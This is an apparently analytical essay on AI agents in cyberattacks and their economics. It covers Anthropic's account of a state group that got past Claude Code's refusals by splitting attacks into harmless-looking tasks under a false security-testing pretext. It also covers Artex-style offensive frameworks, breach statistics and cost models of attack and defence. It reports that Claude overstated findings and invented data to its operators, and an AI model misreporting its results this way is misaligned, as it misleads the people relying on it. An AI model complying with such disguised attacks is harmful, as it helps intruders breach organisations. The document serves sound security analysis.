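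Anthropic recommends that organisations use stricter default settings, multi-factor login and detailed logs, because these can limit an attack even before a particular flaw is patched.

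## What recorded attacks show

Attackers have used AI agents against real organisations since at least 2025, and several companies and governments have published accounts of these attacks. The accounts leave little doubt that agents now do much of the work in such attacks. But none of them includes the number of tokens an intrusion took, so they are weak evidence on whether a bigger reasoning budget leads to more intrusions.

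### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group got into about 10–17% of its targets.

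The operators had built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several Claude agents. Each task looked harmless on its own, and the operators told Claude it was helping a legitimate security company test defences. The agents mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by value. The agents mostly used ordinary open-source tools.

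Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, for example to approve an exploit or decide which data to take. The company gives two examples of how the time divided:

| Part of the attack | AI's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

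If the operators' time had been the only limit, cutting their share of the work to 10–20% would have let them attack five to ten times as many targets. That estimate is probably too high. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the shares, and it's unclear whether they include building the framework.

Anthropic infers that the model worked autonomously partly from the speed of its requests. It first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands in total, often several per second. Speed is weak evidence of autonomy, since an ordinary network scanner also works faster than a person can type. Anthropic also had records of what the agents did, which are much better evidence, but it didn't publish them.

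Claude also often overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes invented data, reporting passwords that didn't work or "secret" information that was already public. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is smaller for claims an agent can test itself, such as whether a password works, than for claims that take knowledge of the subject to judge, such as whether a stolen document is valuable.

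Outsiders have had little to check the account against. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own logs. The *November cyber roundup* from ICAEW, a British accountancy body, contrasts the case with a Google paper from about the same time, which concluded that existing AI attack tools were still being tested and not very successful. Anthropic also sells AI and used the report to recommend AI for defence, although admitting that attackers had tricked its own product was not good publicity.

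I trust the account more on what the agents did than on what it means for other attackers. Anthropic says that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks like this one. The group it caught was well resourced and had built its own framework, so the case doesn't test that claim.

### The rise in autumn 2026

A year later, attackers could get a ready-made framework. Artex, a Chinese tool, uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026), its developer meant it for organisations testing their own defences, but closed its source code in October after South Korea linked the tool to attacks on financial institutions. Security agencies call Artex and similar tools agentic offensive frameworks, which in testing terms are scaffolds built for attack.

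*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the UK's NCSC, reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the tools give attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. The weaknesses involved include default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

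Attackers run these frameworks on cheap open-weight models or on closed models they access through illegal resellers. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones by only a few months, and that delay offers little protection against attacks this simple.

YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that Artex took over a server running GitLab, a program for storing and managing code, for €2. The Dutch NCSC ran the test in its own laboratory, on a server it knew was outdated. If only one server in 100 were as easy to break into, and failed attempts cost the same, each success would cost €200.

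The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a notice about Artex on 13 November. According to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*, a Turkish news report on the notice, attackers have used the tool since at least August and can go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In an October attack through the software supplier ConnectWise, they tried to log in to more than 2,250 customer environments.

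Two more US warnings followed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA did not say how many, as MeriTalk reported in *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. On 5 December, the FBI warned that since at least October, attackers had been using AI to run several stages of their intrusions with limited human involvement.

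Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports, citing the New York Times, that officials increasingly suspect hackers affiliated with China used Artex in recent break-ins at US agencies, including one into a CIA system for analysing public information. The article adds that the agencies haven't publicly confirmed Chinese involvement and that China denies it.

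Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) explains that these tools currently give up stealth for speed. OpenAI's models were also weakest at evasion in the laboratory tests. The records probably over-represent noisy attacks, because defenders can recognise an agent that sends a burst of requests but may miss one that works slowly, or mistake it for a person.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. This shows that a large number of agents can succeed against at least one live system.

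### Counting breaches in Japan

The most detailed figures come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The table combines the monthly counts in Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* with the total of 2,094 reports given in *Double Trouble*, a Nippon.com article. The April to June figure is that total minus the counts for the later months.

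| Period in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April–June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

In October, companies filed about nine times as many reports a day as in the spring and five times as many as in September. The rate was already rising by spring, when it was about 60% higher than the previous fiscal year's average of 3.4 a day (1,256 reports in total).

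The count is of reports rather than attacks, though. A single breach at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. Some companies may have discovered in October that somebody had broken in weeks earlier, perhaps because news of other breaches made them check. The count also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms.

A separate count also rose sharply, but by a factor of 2.4 rather than five. Japan's MM Research Institute recorded 193 incidents in the whole of October, 138% more than in September, according to TRT Haber's Turkish summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

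During October, the evidence linking AI to the breaches became stronger, but only for some of them. On 7 October, Jiji Press' *Japan Firms Increasingly Targeted by Cyberattacks* said only that AI "may be contributing". Two weeks later, the security company GMO Cybersecurity had traced attacks on Japanese companies to six servers, all running Artex. Jiji Press' *Chinese AI Tool Likely Used in Cyberattacks on Japan Firms* reports that eight targeted companies had disclosed breaches, and that GMO blamed a single group for several of the incidents.

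Eight companies would account for under 1% of the 1,133 reports the regulator received between 1 September and 16 October, and its count would exclude any banks among the eight. Other investigators may have linked further breaches to AI, but for most of the 830 October reports, the public evidence of AI involvement is experts' belief that it played a part in many of them.

The rise was also oddly concentrated in Japan. David Gibson, an analyst quoted by the Financial Times, calculates that Japan had about half as many reported attacks per person as the United States from January to September, but 43% more in October. Cheap models and attack frameworks were available to attackers everywhere, so they can't by themselves explain why Japan overtook the United States in a month. GMO found that the six servers attacked Japan almost exclusively. My guess is that one or a few groups chose Japan and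 that AI let them attack far more companies there than they could have by hand.

### Use of AI and the effect of AI

It is easier to establish that attackers used AI than that AI made them more successful. The evidence for each differs between the cases.

| Attacks | Did the attackers use AI? | Did AI cause intrusions that wouldn't otherwise have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes, through Anthropic's own service | Unknown, since a well-resourced state group might have broken in anyway |
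| UK, autumn 2026 | Yes, in incidents across several sectors | Probably, given the NCSC's account of speed and cost, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| Japan, autumn 2026 | Yes for the attacks GMO traced, probably for many others | Probably some, but the attackers' choice of country also matters |
| US, autumn 2026 | Yes, in "numerous" incidents | Plausible, but without a count nobody can estimate how many |

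The UK's NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to the end of August 2026, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The NCSC helped with 337 of these and classed 80 as nationally significant. The "marked rise" began just after that period, so counting the autumn's incidents in the same way would show how large it was.

Even an accurate count of attacks involving AI wouldn't show how many happened because of it. Suppose attacks rise from 100 to 300 a month and all 300 involve AI. If there would have been 100 attacks without AI, it accounts for 200. But if a new group of attackers would have raised the total to 250 with ordinary tools, AI accounts for only 50. The presence of AI in an attack will also become less informative as its use spreads. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, already assumes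 that all attackers use it in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

The same Google research describes attackers whose agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours. People could have done the same with ordinary tools, but more slowly. CISA and the NCSC agree that AI has changed the speed and number of attacks but not the methods. If they are right, judging how much the agents helped requires an estimate of how many organisations the same people would have had time to attack without them, and that estimate is missing.

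There is less agreement about whether AI has enabled unskilled people to carry out attacks. John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, told MeriTalk that the FBI's notice shows how people with limited expertise can quickly gain privileged access. That may be true, but nobody has publicly identified the operators of the six servers in Japan, and the main suspects in the US break-ins are state-linked hackers, so neither case shows a novice succeeding.

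### Missing data on spending

No public case includes all the figures needed to calculate a cost per intrusion. Anthropic gives approximate numbers of targets and successes but no spending figure. The ConnectWise figure covers only attempts, and Japan's regulator reports only successes. The Dutch figure of €2 is the price of a test rather than a real attack.

Without spending figures, it is unclear whether larger budgets caused the autumn rise. A ready-made scaffold, better open-weight models and more attackers could each have caused it, even if attackers spent the same on each target as before. Some attackers may not have paid for their tokens at all. SecurityBrief US reports a case from Google in which an intruder switched on AI services in a victim's cloud account and requested more graphics hardware to keep them running.

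AI companies' logs could fill much of this gap. Anthropic had enough data to estimate request rates and the division of work in the espionage campaign, so it could probably add up the tokens too. A useful release could omit names, but it would list for each target the model, the tokens used, the number of human interventions and whether the attack succeeded.

Attackers probably use more reasoning on targets that resist, so simply comparing success rates across budgets in such logs could make large budgets look useless. Bans might help analysts correct for this. If a company cuts off attackers at moments unrelated to how close they are to success, analysts can treat those attacks as unfinished and estimate a success curve for real attacks, which shows the share of targets breached by the time attackers have used a given amount of reasoning.

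Logs from AI companies don't cover open-weight models that attackers run themselves, and a reseller's account mixes the requests of many customers. In both cases, the best source may be the attackers' own machines, such as the six servers that GMO found, if police can seize them with their records intact. The company Infrawatch has counted 10,848 services running attack frameworks on 8,105 machines, but some of those machines may belong to legitimate testers.

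Defenders can also collect data with decoys, fake systems that no legitimate user would access. The NCSC recommends them because they give early warning and use up an agent's time and attempts. With decoys at several levels of difficulty, researchers could record how long agents try before giving up. These records would include the failed attacks that breach reports leave out. Researchers would still have to estimate how many tokens the agents used from the number and length of their requests.

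## How buying compute differs from hiring experts

Until recently, anyone who wanted more security work done had to find more people who could do it. An operator can now rent compute within hours, point the same agent at many targets and stop paying at any time. If compute can replace experts, the number of attacks will depend more on prices and budgets than on the number of skilled people. So far that is only partly true, because an attack also needs things that compute can't provide.

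### Two different inputs

| | Expert | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to get more | Years of training, or a search for someone already trained | Hours |
| Targets at one time | One or a few | As many as the budget allows |
| Can it refuse? | Yes | Yes, if the developer trained the model to refuse or blocks the user |
| Can it expose the buyer? | Yes, by leaking or getting caught | Yes, if a provider keeps records |
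| Where the skill goes afterwards | To the expert's next job | It stays in the model, for every other customer too |
| Price of the same ability over time | Seldom falls much | Falls quickly |

Peter Williams's career shows that hired experts can take both skills and secrets elsewhere. According to Lawfare, he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, then joined a private company that became the exploit-development arm of the US contractor L3Harris, where he rose to general manager. Over three years from 2022, he stole his employer's exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he was sentenced to 87 months in prison and ordered to forfeit $1.3 million.

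A model can't take a bribe, but the company that runs it can watch its customers, as the espionage group that used Claude discovered.

Skilled defenders are scarce, and nobody has a comparable count of attackers. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* reports the last worldwide headcount by ISC2, a professional body that certifies security workers. ISC2 counted 5.5 million workers in 2024, up 0.1% in a year, and estimated that 10.2 million were needed. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 people, dropped the estimate of workers needed because respondents now worry more about missing skills than missing staff.

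Part of the shortage of security skills comes from a lack of money. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* reports that 29% of respondents said their organisations couldn't afford people with the skills they needed. Cheap compute could help those organisations most directly, provided somebody there can judge the AI's output.

### What buyers pay for exploits

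The price of an exploit can be thousands of times the cost of the tokens that might produce one. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser, according to Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro's *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026) reports that flaws in edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet, sell for much less.

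Sellers may also get much less than the advertised maximums. The Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million, as SecurityWeek reported, while Williams reportedly made $1.3 million from three years of thefts. But he sold components, which may be worth less than complete exploits.

Pesoli and colleagues warn against inferring exploit prices from the cost of running a model. They say the price depends on how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce and exclusive it is, the legal risk, and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to reach the same goal. Buyers pay the most for an exploit that works reliably, avoids detection and belongs to one customer. A flaw that a model found for $2,000 may have none of those qualities.

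Exclusivity is especially hard to buy with compute. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) uses "half-day" for a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about but that someone else will probably find soon, because AI models search the software so heavily. A half-day is briefly worth as much as any other zero-day. d'Antoine, who runs the security firm Margin Research, traces the problem partly to leading exploit researchers who now work for Anthropic and OpenAI. Their skills used to stay inside separate teams but now go into models that many customers share. The short life of a half-day is a problem for an intelligence agency that wants quiet access for years, though it may not matter to a criminal who will use the exploit tomorrow.

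### The attacker scarcity argument

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses "attacker scarcity" for the assumption that few people can carry out sophisticated attacks. Its argument has six steps:

1. Sophisticated attacks take rare expertise and a lot of time.
2. An expert can pursue only a few targets at once, so the number of experts limits the number of attacks.
3. Experts choose valuable targets, so a software company with 50 employees is fairly safe even if its defences are weak.
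4. Defenders therefore plan for a small number of serious attacks.
5. AI makes the steps that used to require an expert cheap, even when a person still directs the attack.
6. Attackers can then afford to go after small companies, and to try more ways into large ones.

The claim that the supply of skilled labour has limited attacks is well supported. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that far more companies are vulnerable than trained attackers can reach. Well-paid software jobs draw capable people away from crime, and the risk of arrest deters others. They cite 2017 research that found turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. At $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks of this work cost $12,000.

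AI might also lead some people to turn to crime full-time. Many people on criminal forums worry about losing their day jobs in IT to AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*.

Many companies also behave as if nobody will attack them. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor login. They suggest this may have been a reasonable gamble while attackers had better targets.

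But the argument applies only to sophisticated attacks. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that most cybercrime already runs on ready-made tools and rented services, so a gang can buy access to a network from a specialist. An attacker with a working password doesn't need an exploit writer to get in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers first got in by abusing login credentials in 22% of breaches and by exploiting a vulnerability in 20%.

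The fifth step holds better for building exploits, which agents now do cheaply, than for evasion, where OpenAI's newest models had barely improved. As for the third step, experts may instead have ignored the small company because it had nothing they could turn into money. If so, cheaper attacks might not change their minds.

### When an attack pays

An attack on one target is worth trying when the chance of success, p, times the value of success to the attacker, V, exceeds the cost, C:

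p × V > C, or V > C / p

If an expert has a 10% chance of success, spending $10,000 on their time is worthwhile only if the prize is above $100,000. If $200 of compute gives the same chance, the prize only has to be above $2,000. The $200 is slightly more than the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, but the 10% is an assumption.

The expert figure is close to one published estimate for criminals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quotes an estimate that some ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, spend at least $100,000 a month. The estimate assumes that a group targets ten companies at a time and one pays. If each round of ten takes a month, the group spends $10,000 per target and needs a $100,000 ransom to break even. The paper calls the estimate questionable because it doesn't specify the size or kind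 of group.

The difference grows with the number of targets:

| Attack on 1,000 targets, 10% success | Experts | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Expert labour at $100 an hour | 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years | None |
| Expected successes | 100 | 100 |
| Prize needed per success | $100,000 | $2,000 |

An attacker who buys compute does not need to recruit people for the break-in itself. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a prototype that uses a language model to run a ransomware attack for under a dollar in tokens. It argues that automation makes smaller victims profitable to extort, whereas gangs in 2025 favoured prominent ones and average payouts exceeded $2 million.

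However, the $2,000 threshold leaves out the people who choose targets, supervise the agents and collect the money. If supervision costs h per target and collecting costs m per success, the condition becomes

V > m + (C + h) / p

Suppose an hour of supervision costs $100 and collecting each payment takes $5,000 of work. The break-even prize is then $8,000 instead of $2,000, and free tokens would lower it only to $6,000. For 1,000 targets, supervision and collection would take 6,000 hours, or three people working for a year. The expert version needs 50 or more people, so the argument about attacker scarcity still holds. But a further fall in token prices would matter much less than the first one did.

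### Choosing targets and collecting the money

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, asks why most internet users escape harm even though many ignore basic precautions. Even if there were two million attackers, two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one. An attacker who wants money must also make a profit on average, after covering failed attacks and the cost of finding victims.

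Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, as with spam. An attack that takes effort for each target is non-scalable. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, explains that attackers who use non-scalable methods need targets whose value is visible and above average, and ignore nearly everyone else.

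By this definition, an agent's attack is still non-scalable, because at $200 per target, attacking 2,000 targets costs twice as much as attacking 1,000. The cost per target has fallen, but an attacker who picks targets badly can still lose money.

Herley's mathematics shows how much the lower cost helps. Let d be the share of possible targets that are viable, meaning that the attack would work and the attacker could profit from it. Let T be the share of attacks that must succeed to break even, which is the cost of an attack divided by its prize. The attacker looks for outward signs of a viable target, such as its industry. When d is small, the signs must satisfy

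(share of viable targets that show them) / (share of other targets that show them) ≥ T / d

Suppose one company in 10,000 is viable and the prize is $100,000. If an attack costs $10,000, the attacker needs one success in ten to break even, so the signs used to choose targets must be about 1,000 times as common among viable companies as among the rest. If an attack costs $200, one success in 500 is enough and the ratio falls to 20. For comparison, Herley calculates a ratio of about 14.5 for mammograms, which have been developed for decades. An attacker who relies on rarer, more telling signs will miss most of the viable companies. Cheap compute therefore makes target selection feasible, though still difficult, where it was almost impossible before.

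If the cost per attack fell below $10, the attacker in this example could attack companies without selecting them, since one chance in 10,000 of winning $100,000 is worth $10. If costs fell 13-fold a year, they would drop from $200 to $10 in about 14 months. But supervision would have to become equally cheap, and attacks on that scale would be hard to hide. Herley notes that mass attacks draw both defenders and rival criminals.

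An attacker who gets in also has to turn that access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Herley concludes that this kind of theft is limited by the difficulty of recruiting mules rather than of stealing passwords, which would explain why stolen logins sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. Ransomware attackers don't need mules because the victim pays them, but somebody still has to negotiate the ransom and launder it.

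Criminals can buy some of this from each other. A ransomware service takes about 20% of the ransom, according to the same quantitative study, and gangs can rent networks of hijacked computers. But these services come from people, who have limited time and can cheat or get arrested. Hughes and colleagues likewise identify the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and managing customers as a main barrier to growth.

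Spies don't have to turn what they steal into money, but they need somebody to decide which documents matter. An AI agent can copy a million files overnight without identifying the ones that would be useful to the government behind the operation.

### Access to the best models

Attackers cannot buy access to some models at any advertised price. OpenAI lets approved defenders use less restricted versions of its models through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports how often three versions of GPT-5.6 answered requests for advanced security work.

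| Version | Who could use it | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Defenders doing more advanced research | 95% |

A public customer with a million dollars gets the same refusals as one with a hundred. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59% in tests designed to trick them into helping with forbidden security tasks.

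Astra still complied with 8.5% of those attempts, but retrying may not be enough for an attacker. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky, so a series of failures may lower the chance that the next attempt works. An attack may also need hundreds of answers. The espionage group got around Claude's refusals by disguising its tasks, which took planning by people who understood the whole attack.

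Attackers can also buy access from illegal resellers or wait a few months for an open-weight model. Forescout, a security company, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 were the most capable models in its tests, and that inexperienced attackers could use both to find and exploit flaws without complex prompts. Restricting access therefore mostly delays attackers, which is valuable if defenders use the time to fix the flaws that the newest models can find.

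### How much AI helps novices and experts

If compute replaces expertise, novices should gain the most from it. RAND tested this for AISI in a randomised trial between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave half of the 157 participants access to leading models of 2025 and set everyone the same three simulated attacks.

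On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical backgrounds. Among those who finished, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of the differences could be due to chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models refused some requests from half of the people using them.

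The novices gained most from AI on the first questions of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it helped them get started, by giving them basic knowledge or motivation, more than it helped them throughout.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running them used simple prompts that required no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. In the earlier trial, people failed at the harder challenges after up to eight hours with a chatbot.

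The models in the retest were newer and did the work themselves instead of advising a person, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. The result still makes the trial a poor guide to what a novice can do today, because the trial measured how much better people became with an AI assistant, while the retest measured whether the work needed a skilled person at all. RAND had chosen the targets, which were undefended, so the retest didn't test the other skills a novice would need.

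Contest results suggest that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong teams without closing it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which teams using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, though the ratio was only 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, but the organiser, Hack The Box, says elite teams with AI worked three to four times as fast. The teams may have differed in other ways, so part of the AI teams' advantage could come from who entered.

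But when Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground criminal forums and chat channels, they found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled. Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts. They also valued the company and status these communities gave them, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

This study came out in March 2026, before the autumn's rise in attacks with ready-made AI frameworks, and it leaves out state hackers and serious organised crime. It is still good evidence that a new ability can exist for some time before many criminals make money from it. The frameworks may have changed this by packaging an agent as the kind of ready-made tool that beginners already preferred.

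Relying on AI can also leave a person unable to judge its work. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026), based on six years of data from a training platform, concludes that learners can now get the right answer without building the skill. In a contest, the platform marks the answer, but a novice running a real attack or a small company checking its own software has to decide which of an agent's findings are true and worth acting on. If fewer learners become experts, attackers and defenders will also have fewer people to turn to when the agents get stuck.

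### Forecasting a threat that money can expand

When labour limits a threat, analysts can estimate its size by counting the groups of attackers. If 50 groups each attack ten companies a month, they make 6,000 attacks a year. That number changes slowly, because new members need training and new groups usually take time to become established.

When compute is the limit, the number of attacking groups is a much weaker guide to the threat. A single group with $1 million for tokens can make 5,000 attempts at $200 each. If the price falls 13-fold, the group can make 65,000 without hiring anyone. Forecasters need to know the cost of an attempt, the attackers' budgets and the models available to attackers. The threat can also jump within weeks of the release of a new model or framework, as may have happened in Japan in October.

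Most real threats probably have several limits, and the tightest one sets the pace:

paid attacks = the smaller of (attempts × success rate) and (successes the group can turn into money)

If the group succeeds in 10% of its 5,000 attempts but can collect from only 100 victims a year, 400 of its break-ins earn nothing. Cheaper tokens would lead to more break-ins, which would harm more victims without raising the group's income. A forecaster could watch the prices of stolen logins and network access on criminal markets. If these fall while money-laundering fees rise, break-ins have become plentiful and the difficulty of cashing out is limiting criminals' income. Espionage and sabotage need separate forecasts because neither depends on payment.

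Even with compute, some targets are also less affordable to attack than others. Suppose $200 buys a 10% chance of breaking into a company, and each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points, following a log-linear success curve. The last column shows how much the target must be worth to justify the final doubling.

| Budget for one target | Chance of success | Cost of the last doubling | Prize needed to justify it |
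|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 15% | $200 | $4,000 |
| $3,200 | 30% | $1,600 | $32,000 |
| $51,200 | 50% | $25,600 | $512,000 |
| $204,800 | 60% | $102,400 | $2,048,000 |

An attacker with $204,800 could spend it all on one company, or spend $200 on each of 1,024 companies and expect to break into about 102. Anyone who just wants money will usually prefer the second option, so small companies face more attacks. Only an attacker who needs one particular target, and values it at millions of dollars, has a reason to spend the whole sum on it. On the hardest targets, the chance of success may not start to rise until the budget reaches tens of thousands of dollars. In that case, a poor attacker who stops at $200 gets nothing. States and rich criminal groups would keep their advantage there, and they can also afford experts for the steps that AI agents still fail.

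## What happens when attackers and defenders can both spend more

Cheaper searches for flaws help both attackers and defenders. Defenders can spend tokens to find a flaw before an attacker does, so the effect on security depends on how the two searches interact. A popular view is that the side that spends more wins.

### Security as proof of work

Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin rely on proof of work, a puzzle that computers can solve only by repeated guessing, so an attacker has to out-compute everyone else. After AISI published its April results on The Last Ones, Breunig argued that security now works the same way, because defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws in a system than attackers will. He expects software teams to add a hardening phase after development and review, in which agents look for exploits until the money runs out. He also expects popular open-source software to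 be safer than code a company writes for itself, because many companies can pay for the search, though he concedes that attackers will also spend more looking for flaws in it.

The $12,500 he gave as the price of an attempt was nearly 30 times the likely cost. The lower cost applies to both attackers and defenders, so it doesn't change which side is ahead, but it means far more people can afford to take part.

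Breunig's claim that returns don't diminish is a bigger problem. AISI reported that models kept making progress up to 100 million tokens, but using ten times as many tokens improved results by at most 59%, so returns per token diminished steeply. The test also measured how far agents got through a network with planted weaknesses, while Breunig's rule is about searching for unknown flaws.

The argument still has a sound core, which a constructed example can show. Suppose both sides search with the same agent, and each flaw in a program takes twice as much searching as the one before. If a flaw costs C dollars to find on average, defenders who spend D dollars miss it with probability e^(−D/C), and attackers who spend A dollars find it with probability 1 − e^(−A/C). Multiplying the two and adding up over all the flaws gives the average number that only the attackers find, which is about

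log₂(1 + A/D)

| Defenders' spending, compared with attackers' | Flaws only attackers find, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 1.6 | 84% |
| The same | 1 | 67% |
| 10 times as much | 0.14 | 13% |
| 100 times as much | 0.014 | 1.4% |

Only the ratio of the attackers' and defenders' budgets matters here, as Breunig's rule implies. But defenders don't become safe by spending slightly more, and the risk never reaches zero.

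Breunig also says that the market value of an exploit sets the cost of security, which is roughly right in this example. If an exploit is worth V dollars and defenders have spent D dollars, the attacker's first dollar of searching returns V/(D × ln 2) on average. Once defenders have spent about 1.4 times V, or $7.2 million for an exploit worth $5 million, searching loses money from the start. That would deter a criminal, but an intelligence agency might keep searching at a loss.

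Everything so far assumes that both sides use equally good agents. antirez, the creator of the database Redis, rejects the comparison with proof of work for this reason. He expects the side with better models and faster access to them to win, rather than the side with more graphics processors. When he gave weak models the code containing the old OpenBSD flaw, they identified suspicious patterns but not how two separate errors combined into a real problem.

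*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested whether agents reviewing a change to a program noticed the vulnerability that the change introduced. With the same scaffold and reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed four that GPT-5.6 Sol found. If defenders had used the newer model and fixed everything it found, an attacker using the older one would have been left with four vulnerabilities. If the defenders had used the older model and the attacker the newer one, the attacker would have had 58.

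### When both budgets grow together

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investments at the same rate. It uses the analogy of a border wall. A wall that covers half the border does little good because the attacker can go around it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value.

For software, they imagine a system with N flaws. Attackers make A discoveries and defenders make D, and each side's discoveries are a random selection of the flaws. Defenders fix whatever they find. The expected number of zero-days left to the attackers is

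min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are 20 flaws and attackers and defenders each find two, the attackers have an average of 2 × 18/20 = 1.8 zero-days. If each side finds ten, the attackers have five. If each finds 18, the attackers have 1.8 again, because the defenders have found nearly all the flaws. Equal budget growth therefore helps attackers when budgets are small and defenders when they are large.

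An attacker often needs only one flaw, so the chance of having at least one is more useful than the average. Suppose each side finds each of the 20 flaws independently with probability q, and defenders fix what they find at once. Attackers then hold a particular flaw that defenders missed with probability q(1 − q), and at least one such flaw with probability

1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^20

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (q) | Unfixed flaws the attacker holds, on average | Chance of holding at least one |
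|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

The risk is the same when attackers and defenders each find 1% of flaws as when they each find 99%, but it is higher in between. If both sides go from finding 10% of flaws to finding 50%, defenders find five times as many flaws but are worse off than before.

Defence wins in the end only if defenders can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence, since interceptors would get in each other's way long before they filled the sky. Equal growth on both sides would then keep favouring attack. In the earlier example, where each flaw takes twice as much searching as the last, equal growth favours neither side until the supply of harder flaws runs out.

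### Slow repairs, shared tools and new code

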